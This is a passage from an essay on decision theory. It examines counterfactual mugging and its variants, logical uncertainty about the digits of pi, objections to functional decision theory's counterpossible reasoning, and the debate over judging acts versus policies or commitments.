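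He then tried to restore his argument by making the game uneven. Omega asks for $100 after heads but $200 after tails, so an agent who decides consistently might pay one sum and not the other. Leong suspected that she would then have to consider whole strategies. The change seems too small to make this necessary. An agent who thinks it worth paying $100 for $10,000 will probably think the same about $200. After tails, paying is better whenever it raises the chance of the reward by more than 2 percentage points. If Omega asked for $9,000 after tails, the increase would have to exceed 90 percentage points, and the answer would depend much more on how closely she thought her responses to heads and tails matched.

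### Paying here and refusing in the one-sided case

The same commenter objected that the two-sided game gives nobody a reason to pay in the one-sided case. If the agent responds the same way to heads and tails, paying in the two-sided game is correlated with a prediction that earns her $10,000 in the actual world. She can therefore pay for her own sake, as she would cooperate with a twin or take one box in Newcomb's problem when box B is opaque. In the one-sided case, only a version of her who saw heads could have benefited.

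Leong agreed that paying in one game doesn't commit anyone to paying in the other. But he thought the two-sided game still removed the strongest objection to paying, which is that an agent should consider only possibilities consistent with what she knows. If she has to evaluate policies instead, he argued, the symmetry of the coin makes paying the natural choice in the one-sided case too, provided her attitude to risk is reasonable. He doubted intermediate positions, such as caring about counterfactual selves only in cases that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, which seemed arbitrary to him, though he admitted he had no solid argument against it.

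The forgetting rule in *Operationalizing FDT* offers a less arbitrary intermediate position. An agent who follows it keeps the result of the toss in both games and recalculates Omega's prediction for each output she considers. If her responses match, she pays in the two-sided game because the prediction affects what she receives after tails. She refuses in the one-sided game because the prediction affects her only after heads. She follows the same rule in both games and doesn't have to care about a version of herself who doesn't exist.

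Timeless decision theory gives the same two answers when the agent updates. In a related game, Omega has her play an ordinary prisoner's dilemma against the version of her who saw the other side of the coin. A commenter first thought that a timeless decision theorist would defect, for the same reason she refuses to pay in the one-sided case. Another pointed out that her algorithm's output determines what the counterfactual version does, and so affects Omega's actual prediction. The first commenter then agreed that the theorist would cooperate.

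### A million dollars of damage

In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong raises the stakes. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the agent would have chosen after the other result, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells her how the coin landed, explains the whole game and asks for $1. After she decides, Omega opens the envelope. If Omega predicted that she would have refused, it does $1,000,000 worth of damage to her.

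Scott Garrabrant says that every argument for utility he knows of assumes or implies that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently." Leong designed the game to challenge this assumption. In it, refusing to give up a trivial sum does enormous harm in the other outcome. Someone who doesn't care about that outcome will refuse whichever way the coin lands, and so suffers the harm either way.

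One reader still said he would refuse, because he could be punished only by way of a version of himself who didn't exist. Another replied that the prediction in the envelope is a fact about the actual world. The first reader had just said he would refuse whichever way the coin landed, so he should expect Omega to have written that down.

This is a good answer to the reader, but it also weakens Leong's case against Garrabrant's assumption. The damage happens in the actual world, so an agent who cares only about that world has a reason to pay if her responses match. With the higher stakes, even a very weak link between her responses is enough, since paying $1 is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the damage by more than one in a million. If her responses varied independently, then once she had seen the result, paying would cost her $1 and gain her nothing.

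A third reader noticed that Omega offered a reward in the original game but makes a threat in this one. The reader described Yudkowsky's view as being that an agent should respond to bribes but resist extortion, because giving in invites more of it. Leong answered that nobody will ever find out what the agent does, that the agent can't deter Omega, and that Omega will never repeat the demand. A functional decision theorist needs only the point about deterrence. Refusing to pay a blackmailer makes the blackmail letter less likely, but Omega makes its demand whatever it predicts, so refusing doesn't prevent it.

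### A side bet on the coin

Cousin_it also offered an argument about the one-sided case itself, which needs no link between responses to different observations. Suppose that the agent can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. Someone who refuses to pay Omega and places no bet gets nothing. Someone who pays can bet $5,050 on tails:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
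| refuse Omega, no bet | $0 | $0 |
| pay Omega, bet $5,050 on tails | $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950 | $5,050 − $100 = $4,950 |

The stake is half the $10,100 difference between gaining $10,000 and losing $100, so it makes her two outcomes equal.

The same method works against any bet the refuser makes. If the refuser bets *X* dollars on heads, she gets *X* after heads and −*X* after tails. The payer bets *X* − 5,050 on heads, or the corresponding amount on tails if this is negative. She then gets:

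- after heads: $10,000 + *X* − $5,050 = *X* + $4,950
- after tails: −(*X* − $5,050) − $100 = −*X* + $4,950

The payer is $4,950 ahead of the refuser in both outcomes. The refuser can't get ahead of her in both. However the two of them bet, the payer's lead after heads and her lead after tails add up to $9,900, so she must be ahead in at least one outcome.

The bet removes risk aversion as a reason to refuse before the toss, since it turns a gamble worth $4,950 on average into a certain $4,950. Leong objected that the one-sided case allows no bet beforehand, because the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. If she had heard of it earlier, she could simply have committed herself to paying.

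Even if she had been able to bet, she would face the same choice after tails. She would have won $5,050, and paying Omega would leave her with $4,950. If she took the result as given, she would keep the $100. But Omega would have foreseen this, so if the coin had landed heads, she would have lost her $5,050 stake and received nothing from Omega.

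## When the coin is a fact of mathematics

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced Omega's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which, unlike a coin flip, could never have turned out differently. Omega finds that the digit is 8 and asks the agent for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay on an even digit.

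If the agent has never looked up or calculated this digit, she should think odd and even equally likely. This is logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about something that logic and mathematics already settle. Before she knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, the same as with the coin, and she would gladly sign a contract to pay. Now suppose she works out the digit herself and gets 8, so that paying will cost her $100 and gain her nothing.

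Causal and evidential theorists refuse to pay, as they did after the coin toss. An agent who uses the forgetting rule in *Operationalizing FDT* without an added commitment also refuses, because the digit isn't downstream of her choice. An updateless theorist paid after the coin toss by going back to the probabilities she had before it, but with the digit it is unclear what she should go back to.

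### Why a digit is harder to forget

To imagine that the coin landed heads, the agent only has to suppose that it started spinning slightly differently. Even if the world is deterministic, a different starting position contradicts nothing in mathematics, so she can work out the consequences as far as she likes. But the definition of pi fixes every digit, so if she imagines that an even digit is odd, anyone in the imagined world who calculated far enough would reach a contradiction. She gave the digit a probability of one half of being odd only because she didn't yet know it.

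The LessWrong user Nisan makes a similar point in *Counterfactuals thick and thin*. In ordinary cases, we can use a causal model of the world to determine which claims about what would have happened are correct, but nobody has anything comparable for logical uncertainty.

Omega has a difficulty of its own. When the digit is odd, it must predict what the agent would do if the digit were even, and how hard this is depends on how she learns the result:

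| How the agent learns the result | Could the result have been different? | How Omega can predict her response to the other result |
|---|---|---|
| Omega tells her how a coin landed | yes | run her decision procedure on the other message |
| Omega picks a position at random and tells her whether that digit of pi is even | yes, because Omega could have picked another position | run her decision procedure on the other message |
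| Omega tells her whether the 10,000th digit is even | no | run her decision procedure on the other message, although the message is false |
| She calculates the 10,000th digit herself | no | alter her calculation |

In the third case, her response to the message is still well defined, because a procedure can take a false message as input. The fourth case is harder, and a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that it isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to know what she would do after verifying that it was even, but anyone who checked would find that it was odd. Omega could suppose that her calculation malfunctioned, but the commenter noted that this brings in doubts about her own mind.

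Martín Soto describes the same obstacle in a 2023 draft report on logical updatelessness, which means not letting mathematical discoveries change one's policy. Omega could simulate the agent and falsify the part of her reasoning that works out whether the digit is even, but Soto sees no principled way to single out that part. A reader replied that some part of the computation must obviously be working out the answer. But the agent might check her answer by a second method, and Omega would have to falsify that too, along with anything else she could use to catch the error.

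### No natural moment to return to

An agent who reasons from any moment shortly before a physical coin is tossed will give heads a probability of one half. With the mathematical coin, no event made the digit even. Only the agent's knowledge changed, and that depends on how fast she calculates. Suppose one agent worked out the digit this morning and another came into existence with a table of digits in her memory. They know the same facts and face the same Omega, but only the first has an earlier state of ignorance to reason from.

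Let *p* be the probability of an odd digit from whichever standpoint she adopts. Paying is worth *p* × $10,000 − (1 − *p*) × $100, which is more than refusing whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. She therefore doesn't need to know exactly how uncertain she was before the discovery. Paying is better from almost any standpoint before it, and refusing is better from any standpoint after it.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* draws an uncomfortable conclusion from this reasoning. Suppose an AI treats logical uncertainty enough like ordinary uncertainty to bet on digits of pi. Before it learns any mathematical fact, it will want to commit its later self to the policy that looks best then. To stay consistent over time, it seems to need a "logical prior" that never changes. It would then have to keep paying Omega even when the digit became as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

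An agent who went back that far would also have trouble working out what to do. She needs arithmetic to find that paying is worth $4,950, so she would have to use some mathematical facts while treating others as open, and the logical prior would have to specify which.

### Supposing a different output

FDT faces a version of this problem even when Omega uses an ordinary coin, because the agent supposes that her decision procedure returns something it doesn't return. When Omega uses a digit of pi instead, she makes a second impossible supposition, about the digit, and a good account of the first may not help with it.

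Schwarz has three worries about the agent's supposition concerning her own output. The first, which also arose in the case of the visible full box, is that everything follows from a contradiction, so the supposition gives the agent no basis for choosing. MacAskill reaches a similar result by imagining the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is false. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, the world he imagines has no atoms or electrons and would be worthless whatever the agent chose.

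The second worry is that the supposition makes the agent's probabilities inconsistent. In ordinary probability theory, if someone is certain of one claim and it entails another, she must be certain of the other too. Say FDT in fact returns "one box", but the agent supposes that it returns "two boxes". She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise she couldn't evaluate anything. Arithmetic entails that FDT returns "one box", so she would have to give "two boxes" a probability of zero, but also a probability of one because she is supposing it.

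The third is about whether FDT's other outputs stay fixed. If they don't, Schwarz points out, FDT may recommend an act because a different act has advantages in a different problem. He adds that philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event happened at a particular time. But he says there are no good models for supposing general claims with no time or place, such as claims about what FDT recommends, even when those claims could be true.

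Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Besides citing mathematicians who reason about unproved conjectures, they point out that ordinary people can tell when someone is predicting them and work out how their choices bear on the prediction, so workable heuristics must exist even if nobody has written them down. This reply has some force while the agent is deliberating, because she doesn't yet know which output is impossible. It has much less force once she has calculated the digit, because she is then like a mathematician who has proved a conjecture rather than one who wonders whether it is false.

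### Taking the graph as given

Before settling on formula 4, Yudkowsky and Soares write a version of FDT that doesn't need a graph:

FDT\*(*P*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E( *V* | true(FDT(*P*, *x*) = *a*) )

The "true" operation takes a logical statement and revises *P* to describe a scenario in which the statement holds. With it, one could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false (both are unproved). The paper concedes that it's unclear how to define this operation, so it requires someone to supply the graph *G* instead. It says some functional theorists hope for a way to condition probabilities on false logical statements, but nobody has a formal definition of that either.

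A graph deals with many of Schwarz's worries. The agent recomputes only the variables that the arrows reach, so she doesn't have to accept everything that follows from a contradiction. The graph also specifies which of her other outputs stay the same. But whoever draws the graph has to answer Schwarz's questions first. MacAskill concludes that without an account of how to draw it, FDT is less a new decision theory than "a promissory note".

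Even a perfect graph wouldn't determine whether the agent who knows the digit pays. It would have arrows from her output to her payment and to Omega's prediction, but none to the digit. Her decision then depends on *P*. If *P* gives an odd digit a probability of one half, she pays under formula 4. If *P* already contains the 10,000th digit, she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would hope to see most of the probability for 6288 + 1048 on 7336, so *P* evidently contains some arithmetic, but the formula takes *P* as given and doesn't specify how much.

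### Which algorithm is running

The graph also has to show which physical processes compute the agent's function. MacAskill thinks there is often no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever ours would show none, and none wherever ours would show one. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the calculator computes the sum and then negates it, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If the sign means "positive" there, the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. The device is physically the same in both cases. He argues that whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm likewise depends on how someone chooses to interpret it, and so does the choice between one box and two.

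A functional decision theorist has a partial answer. Someone who knows either calculator's notation can work out what the other will display, because the two displays vary together systematically. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to connect her simulation's output to filling the box, and that connection shows how to read the output. The agent only needs to know that a different output would correspond to a different amount in the box.

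This doesn't answer a second objection from MacAskill. Most accounts of physical computation allow many ways to match a process's states to an algorithm's steps, so a single process may count as running many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might match FDT's algorithm under some mapping, and the agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice of box. A theorist could allow only simple mappings, but she would need to say how simple, and two people with different standards might draw different graphs. Demski replied that the problems behind this indeterminacy also affect other theories. EDT, for example, has difficulty with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about what they will do.

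MacAskill also suspects that a trivial change can switch FDT's advice. Suppose some physical process makes people likely to take one box and also puts money in box B. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends both boxes. Now suppose that an agent inspects the process and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends one box, and he thinks it arbitrary that an agent's involvement should matter so much. A defender of FDT can reject that presumption. In the example from *Cheating Death in Damascus* where a predictor looks only at eye colour, FDT recommends both boxes even though an agent makes the forecast. FDT's advice depends on whether the forecast depends on the chooser's decision function.

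His argument is stronger when he describes a series of cases in which the process gradually becomes more like a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares treat dependence as a matter of degree, so the value of taking one box could rise gradually along the series. The recommended act would still switch where one option's value overtakes the other's, as it does under any theory. But this answer requires a measure of how strongly two processes depend on the same function, and nobody has supplied one.

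### Making the supposition possible

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), Kocurek argues that most agents don't need to suppose anything impossible about their output. He is a causal theorist but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. In his view, "my decision algorithm" can be read in two ways. Similarly, if 17 won the lottery, "the winning lottery number could have been higher" is true if it means that another number could have won, but false if it means that 17 could have been more than 17. The agent may be supposing that the function she actually uses returns something else, which is impossible, or that whatever function she used would have returned something else, which is possible because she might have used a different one.

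On the second reading, the predictor would have examined a different algorithm and made a different forecast, so the agent still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz similarly proposed that she suppose she was a different kind of agent. According to Kocurek, the impossible reading matters only to an agent who is certain which function she uses. If she is also certain that she would use the same function even if its output were different, then, with some modest further assumptions, the two readings coincide. Few people have this certainty, since they don't know what function they use. A program that can read its own source code might have it, as might a decision theorist who was sure she would follow FDT whatever it recommended.

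For such agents, Kocurek offers a way to keep probabilities coherent. The rules of probability use words such as "not" and "or", which a theorist can interpret in one sense while the agent reasons with another. Intuitionist logicians, for instance, don't accept that every statement is either true or false. A theorist can say that an intuitionist isn't certain of "A or not-A" in the intuitionist's sense, while "A or not-A" in the theorist's sense still has probability one. Kocurek treats an impossible supposition as a shift in what the agent's words mean. Evaluating it involves finding interpretations under which it is true and checking whether the consequence is also true under them. He admits that there are a vast number of interpretations and that context has to determine which are reasonable.

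None of this helps the agent decide what to do about a digit she knows. She might have used a different algorithm, but the 10,000th digit of pi would still have been even. She could reinterpret "pi" as the name of another number whose 10,000th digit is odd. This would let her reason about an odd digit without contradiction, but it wouldn't explain why she should give that case half the weight when she decides whether to hand over $100.

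### Two ways to avoid impossible worlds

Jessica Taylor's work on the same problem starts with a robot that learns its source code is A. The robot chooses action X, later simulates A and finds that A returns X. It still wants to say that it could have chosen Y. But a world in which A returns Y is incoherent, so Taylor looks for ways to avoid relying on such a world.

Taylor first proposes that there is no fact about what would have happened. While the robot deliberates, it doesn't know what it will do. It considers statements of the form "if I do Y, then Q", which count as true whenever it doesn't do Y, and picks the action with the best guaranteed result. A known flaw is that if the robot becomes certain it will choose X, then "if I do Y, something terrible will happen" is automatically true, and the robot may choose X for that reason alone. Taylor says the approach leads most naturally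 to timeless decision theory. An agent who follows that theory uses everything it has established so far, so once it knows the digit is even, it keeps its $100.

Taylor came to prefer her second proposal, in which the robot's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had chosen Y, its code would have been different from A, and it would have seen that different code when it looked. Its programmers would have written different code, for reasons further back in time. This makes every world the robot considers consistent.

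Demski objected that these worlds might be very unlike ours. A robot might learn over many rounds that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. The likeliest world in which its code sends it right after that experience might be one where going right usually pays $100. The robot would then go right and collect $5. Taylor replied that it is stranger to imagine a perfect maximiser choosing the worse option. Another reader proposed changing as little as possible, so that the code is exactly like A except in what it returns here. This makes Demski's unfamiliar worlds with high payoffs less of a problem, but leaves open what else about the programmers should change.

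In reply to a question about a related case, Taylor said that an agent using the second proposal should set aside observations but keep what she has learned by logic. Such an agent pays Omega after the coin toss, but refuses once she has proved that the digit is even. This rule is clear, but it brings back a distinction that *Operationalizing FDT* describes as ugly, between doing a sum in one's head and reading the answer on a calculator.

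### Rewinding the reasoner

An agent who wants to pay needs a standpoint from which an odd digit still seemed possible. She could use an earlier state of her own reasoning. A logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them, makes this precise. At an early step it might give the 10,000th digit a 50% chance of being odd, and at a late step almost no chance. The agent pays if she judges policies by the probabilities from the early step.

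The answer is definite once someone has picked the step. At a very early step, an inductor may not assign sensible probabilities to claims about Omega or about what paying leads to. Suppose she picks a step at which the inductor is reliable on simple sums but not on the digits of pi. She then pays Omega over the 10,000th digit and refuses to pay over 2 + 2 = 4, which many people would find reasonable. But at a still earlier step she would have wanted to bind herself to pay in both cases, so she gives up the consistency over time that was the reason for going back to an earlier step.

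One participant in a LessWrong discussion of counterfactual mugging gives a reason for judging the decision from a point in the agent's past. An agent has to learn how to reason, and she handles new problems by generalising from similar ones. If similar puzzles have taught her that paying is the better policy on average, she has in effect already thought about this one. That would explain why a well-trained agent pays, but it is less helpful to someone who has never met anything like Omega's request.

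The other option is to construct a logical prior from scratch. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt made at the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. It considers theories that label every mathematical statement true or false but may contradict themselves. A theory's quality is the probability that it obeys a randomly chosen consistency rule, such as "exactly one of A and not-A is true", so a consistent theory has a quality of one. A statement's quality is the highest quality of any theory that labels it true, so a false claim about a distant digit can still have a high quality.

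The participants had trouble with the next step, in which Omega has to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different. A score for how nearly consistent a claim is doesn't determine what a particular agent would do if the claim were true, or explain why someone who knows the claim is false should give it weight.

Soto's own work also uses logical inductors. A commenter in 2026 doubted that logical inductors provide a general solution, because they risk fixing too much detail. The commenter also said Soto was interested in whether an imagined world with a different mathematical fact could remain stable however much computing power one applied to it. An agent could consult such a world without running into a contradiction, but would still have to decide whether that world mattered to her.

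### Whether the other digit has to be real

In a second 2026 post, Schmied argues that nobody can settle such cases without stating metaphysical assumptions. He considers an agent who had no chance to commit herself, such as one who receives a blackmail letter the moment she comes into existence. Everyone agrees it would have been useful to be the kind of agent who refuses. But he thinks that to justify refusing now, she has to believe something unusual: that she may be making her own reality impossible, that she can change the past, or that other realities matter. He finds such views plausible and objects only to leaving them unstated. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory requires no particular doctrine of free will or possible worlds. Schmied accepts this about the theory's formulas, but not about the reasons for following them.

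Several readers disagreed. One said that an agent can call an act good if it belongs to the strategy with the best results, without believing that any other reality exists. Another pointed out that causal theorists in a deterministic world also consider acts that will never happen. Schmied answered that a causal theorist can choose the option she is considering and so make it actual, whereas the functional theorist regards her own present situation as impossible.

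A third reader gave an example from poker, where the best strategy may be to roll dice and sometimes fold, even in a single game against an alien the player will never meet again. No game theorist, the reader said, thinks the player needs metaphysics to fold. Schmied replied that people's intuitions about poker come from playing it repeatedly. A deeper flaw in the example is that a player in equilibrium randomises only between moves that are equally good against her opponent's strategy, so she loses nothing by folding, whereas she would lose $100 by paying Omega.

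The readers are right that the calculation needs no belief in other worlds, but Schwarz asked why its result should matter to someone who knows which world she is in. A metaphysical claim is one way to answer him, and several are available for an ordinary coin. Modal realism, for example, holds that every possible world is as real as ours, so the person who saw heads exists somewhere and gets the $10,000. Dai, commenting on Schmied's post, noted that this kind of view fits updatelessness about ordinary observations very well, but he finds it unclear what view would fit updatelessness about mathematical facts. The 10,000th digit of pi is the same in every possible world, so an agent who paid after tails for the sake of a real person who saw heads would have no such person to pay for when the digit replaces the coin.

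Schmied suggested treating the discovery of a mathematical fact as another experience that might mislead her. The digit might really be odd, in which case she falsely thinks it is even and her decision to pay will earn $10,000. By the earlier sum, this possibility favours paying if she thinks it is more than about 1% likely. She would have less doubt than that about a calculation she had checked carefully, unless she thought Omega simulates people with falsified calculations whenever the digit is odd. If she takes that seriously, even a causal theorist in her position might pay, provided she cares about the real agent. Schmied recognised that the suggestion might fail for someone who could hold the whole calculation in her head at once. Most people can do that with 2 + 2 = 4, and would refuse to pay if Omega asked for $100 on the grounds that 4 is even.

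## Judging the act, the policy or the commitment

Two people can agree about every payoff in the hitchhiker's case and still disagree about whether she acts rationally when she pays the driver. One asks what paying can still bring about, while the other asks whether paying is part of the best policy she could have had. A third may think she has a separate reason to pay because she committed to it in the desert, or would have if she had thought about it. Part of the dispute over FDT comes from some people applying "rational" to the act and others to the policy or the commitment.

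### Rational dispositions that lead to irrational acts

Causal theorists judge an act by what it can still bring about. Schwarz says that how a situation arose is generally irrelevant to which choice is right, and that decision theorists have long accepted that people sometimes do better by being irrational. The usual reply to one-boxers who point to their wealth comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whom Meacham (2010) quotes in *Binding and Its Consequences*. They say that if a good predictor pays people for predictable irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, one-boxers get the million because the predictor favours one-boxing, which doesn't make one-boxing rational.

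One of Schwarz's readers thought the agent needed only to make others believe she was irrational. In Newcomb's problem, she would do best if the predictor expected her to take one box and she then took both. Schwarz agreed, but said she would also do better if she really were irrational and always had been, because the predictor would then very probably have put the million in the box.

Parfit separated dispositions from acts in the same way in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats have no effect on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though he acts irrationally under its influence.

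Another of Parfit's examples resembles the blackmail letter. Two people share an island. One has a bomb that could destroy the island and always carries out his threats, even at the cost of his own life, so the other has to work for him. The worker frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats and believes it is rational to do so. Then the man with the bomb forgets this change and threatens to blow them both up to get a coconut. The worker refuses, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one.

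Gibbard and Harper's reply works when a predictor rewards irrationality, but judging acts one at a time can also end badly when nobody rewards irrationality. Meacham discusses an example by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one at ever shorter intervals. To her, the first piece is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden, which reduces her total by 10. Accepting one more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she gains by accepting each piece whatever she does with the others. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had 0 by declining every piece, or about 0.999 by stopping after ten.

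Arntzenius and his colleagues blame this result on Eve's inability to bind herself, not on her decision theory. Meacham generalises their defence into the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. A causal theorist could say the same about the hitchhiker, who would gladly have signed a contract. Meacham rejects the principle because he thinks it has similar problems to an earlier defence of decision theories that appealed to "mixed" acts (those in which an agent randomises between her options). The principle also seems an odd way to defend a theory of choice, since agents need advice that suits the abilities they have.

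A reader of Schwarz's blog proposed a more ordinary example in 2022. An aeroplane has three identical autopilots, and a circuit carries out any command that at least two of them give. Occasionally a cosmic ray makes one autopilot fail. In Schwarz's version, three human pilots with the same data vote on whether to fly on or land early. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would mean that something had gone wrong and they should land early. Each pilot therefore has a causal reason to vote for landing early, so they land early on every flight. Schwarz thinks that intuitively they should vote to fly on, as EDT recommends, and he found it perplexing that CDT seems to require the opposite. For the autopilots, he suggested a design in which each one decides as if the others weren't there.

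### A criterion of rightness and a decision procedure

Schwarz's design works because an autopilot can follow one rule while an engineer judges it by another. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses a similar distinction, common in moral philosophy, between a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is the method someone uses to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules such as not bringing out her queen too early. Similarly, someone could act rightly by the utilitarian criterion all her life without having heard of utilitarianism, and learning about it might make her act worse by that criterion.

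A theory can also judge things other than acts, such as rules, characters and dispositions. MacAskill's example is Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, which judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best set. An act can then be right even if another act would have had better consequences. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue in this indirect way, asking which procedure would earn an agent the most over her life and then judging her acts by that procedure. CDT and EDT judge acts directly, so he finds it odd to compare FDT with them as a rival.

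He adds that the best procedure for a real person would be a collection of rough rules, because no brain could do the calculations that FDT, CDT or EDT requires. Which procedure is best also depends on the world. If his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he says, he would hope that she followed EDT. A commenter objected that once she is born, her decision theory makes no difference to her genes. The objection is fair if he is choosing a theory for its effects on her. His hope makes sense only as a hope for good news about her, which is an evidential standard. So people who rank procedures instead of acts still have to decide whether to rank them by their effects or by what they are evidence of.

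MacAskill proposes Global CDT, under which anything that can be judged, including acts and dispositions, is right if it has the best expected effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person someone is. He sees no contradiction in this, because cooperating is an irrational act that results from a disposition it is rational to have.

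Demski replied in a comment that FDT evaluates the output of an algorithm for a given input, which MacAskill could add to his list. Changing what the agent's algorithm returns when it sees the bomb also changes what the predictor's simulation returned. "Left" is therefore the best output by Global CDT's own standard, although Right is the best act. MacAskill can consistently accept both judgements because they concern different things. But the agent in front of the boxes produces the output by performing the act, so she can't follow both.

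Demski also thinks the levels ought to agree, so that the best procedures follow the best policies and the best policies lead to the best acts. Another commenter turned this into a criterion of rightness. On this version of FDT, the right act is the one that would be chosen by the agent a causal theorist would build before the problem began. This answers the complaint that FDT offers only a procedure, but it doesn't explain why someone should still judge the act from the builder's position once the problem has begun.

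### Acts that belong to the best policy

Several philosophers arrived at similar views independently of the work on FDT. In his referee's report, Schwarz complained that the draft did not mention two very similar theories, Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory and the one David Gauthier set out in *Morals by Agreement*.

Gauthier's later article, *Assure and Threaten* (1994), gives a more cautious test. Someone who has sincerely promised to do something should do it if she expects to end up better off than if she had never made the promise. The hitchhiker passes this test, because she is alive and only $1,000 poorer. A single deterrent threat that has failed does not pass, because carrying it out would leave the agent worse off than if she had never made it. The same comparison can be applied to the policies that an updateless theorist recommends:

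| What she sees, and the updateless policy | Result of following it now | Likely result if she had never had it | Should she follow it by Gauthier's comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a full box: leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | yes |
| the city: pay the driver | −$1,000 | death in the desert | yes |
| a blackmail letter: refuse | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | no |
| a bomb in Left: take Left | death | −$100 | no |
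| tails: pay Omega | −$100 | $0 | no |

This pattern will appeal to readers who would pay the driver but not burn to death. But it leaves at least one hard verdict. A predictor woke the woman because she would later cut off her leg, and she still has to cut it off, since otherwise she would probably have stayed asleep.

Applying the test also loses much of the benefit that the policies were meant to provide. If a blackmailer knows that someone will stop refusing as soon as a letter arrives, he has no reason not to send one, because her policy is in effect to pay. For the same reason, a predictor who foresees that she will take Right on seeing a bomb will put one in Left, and Omega will give her nothing after heads. A follower of Gauthier can accept these losses in order to avoid ever carrying out a policy that has left her worse off, but she can't also claim the benefits of being someone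 who refuses.

Fisher judges an act by the disposition it would be best to have, which raises the question of when to assess the disposition. Before the coin lands, a disposition to pay Omega is worth having. Once the agent knows that it landed tails, a causal theorist can no longer count any benefit from heads, so the disposition only costs the agent money. Schmied makes this objection to Global CDT and expects it to apply to Fisher and Gauthier too. A theory of dispositions can require payment only if it assesses them from the perspective before the coin lands, as UDT does with policies.

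Under Meacham's own alternative, cohesive decision theory, an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do. He puts it forward in a footnote, mainly to show that not every decision rule leads to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves. The theory is very close to UDT, but it doesn't use a logical notion of dependence between algorithms. An agent who follows its causal version therefore defects against a twin in a distant room, even though she leaves the $1,000 beside a full box.

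Critics can ask defenders of all these theories the same question they ask rule-consequentialists. If a policy matters only because of its results, why follow it when the agent knows that breaking it would have better results? Policy theorists can reply that the predictor responded to the agent's whole policy, so a policy with an exception for this case would have put her in a different situation. That explains why planning the exception would have left her worse off. A critic will say that she loses nothing by making it now, which is Parfit's point about the coconut.

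### Assigning acts and assigning rules

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs to distinguish precisely between judging an act and judging a policy. These graphs have two levels. The lower level contains ordinary events, which in Newcomb's problem include the agent's decision *D*, the prediction and her payoff *U*. Each event has a "mechanism" on the upper level, which determines how the event responds to those that influence it. The mechanism for her decision is her decision rule, *R*. An arrow runs from *R* to the mechanism for the prediction, because the predictor forecasts her decision by working out her rule.

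In this notation, formula 3, which a causal theorist uses to judge an act *d* after observing *x*, becomes

E( *U* | do(*D* = *d*), OBS = *x* ).

The intervention cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the act indicates nothing about the rule or the prediction. An updateless theorist judges a rule *r* by computing

E( *U* | do(*R* = *r*) ).

She makes no cut between her rule and the prediction, and the formula contains no observation.

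If the graph shows only physical causation, each formula corresponds to an experiment. To test acts, an experimenter would wait until people were facing the two transparent boxes, then assign each person an act at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. Whether box B was full or empty, those assigned both boxes would get $1,000 more than those assigned only box B. To test rules, she would assign each person a rule before the predictor made a forecast. People told to leave the $1,000 when box B was full would then be far richer on average than those told always to take both boxes.

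A causal theorist and an updateless theorist can expect the same results from both trials but disagree about which trial should guide an agent who has already seen a full box. The causal theorist will say that only an act can still be assigned. The updateless theorist will say that the agent's response to a full box is part of her rule, and that the predictor has already acted on it.

This choice of standpoint is separate from the choice of counterfactual. In a prisoner's dilemma with a twin, neither player observes anything before choosing, so it makes no difference whether they update. The only disagreement is about whether one twin's rule depends on the other's. MacDermott and colleagues describe a similar distinction, from Scott Garrabrant, between an agent who chooses for herself, here and now, and one who chooses for agents like her in situations like hers. They treat this as a disagreement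 about which notion of causation to use.

FDT needs the logical notion of a counterfactual, but nobody can yet describe a trial that would change a function's output everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that EDT without updating is probably an adequate substitute. It requires only observations of how agents with different rules fare, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

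### Keeping to a plan

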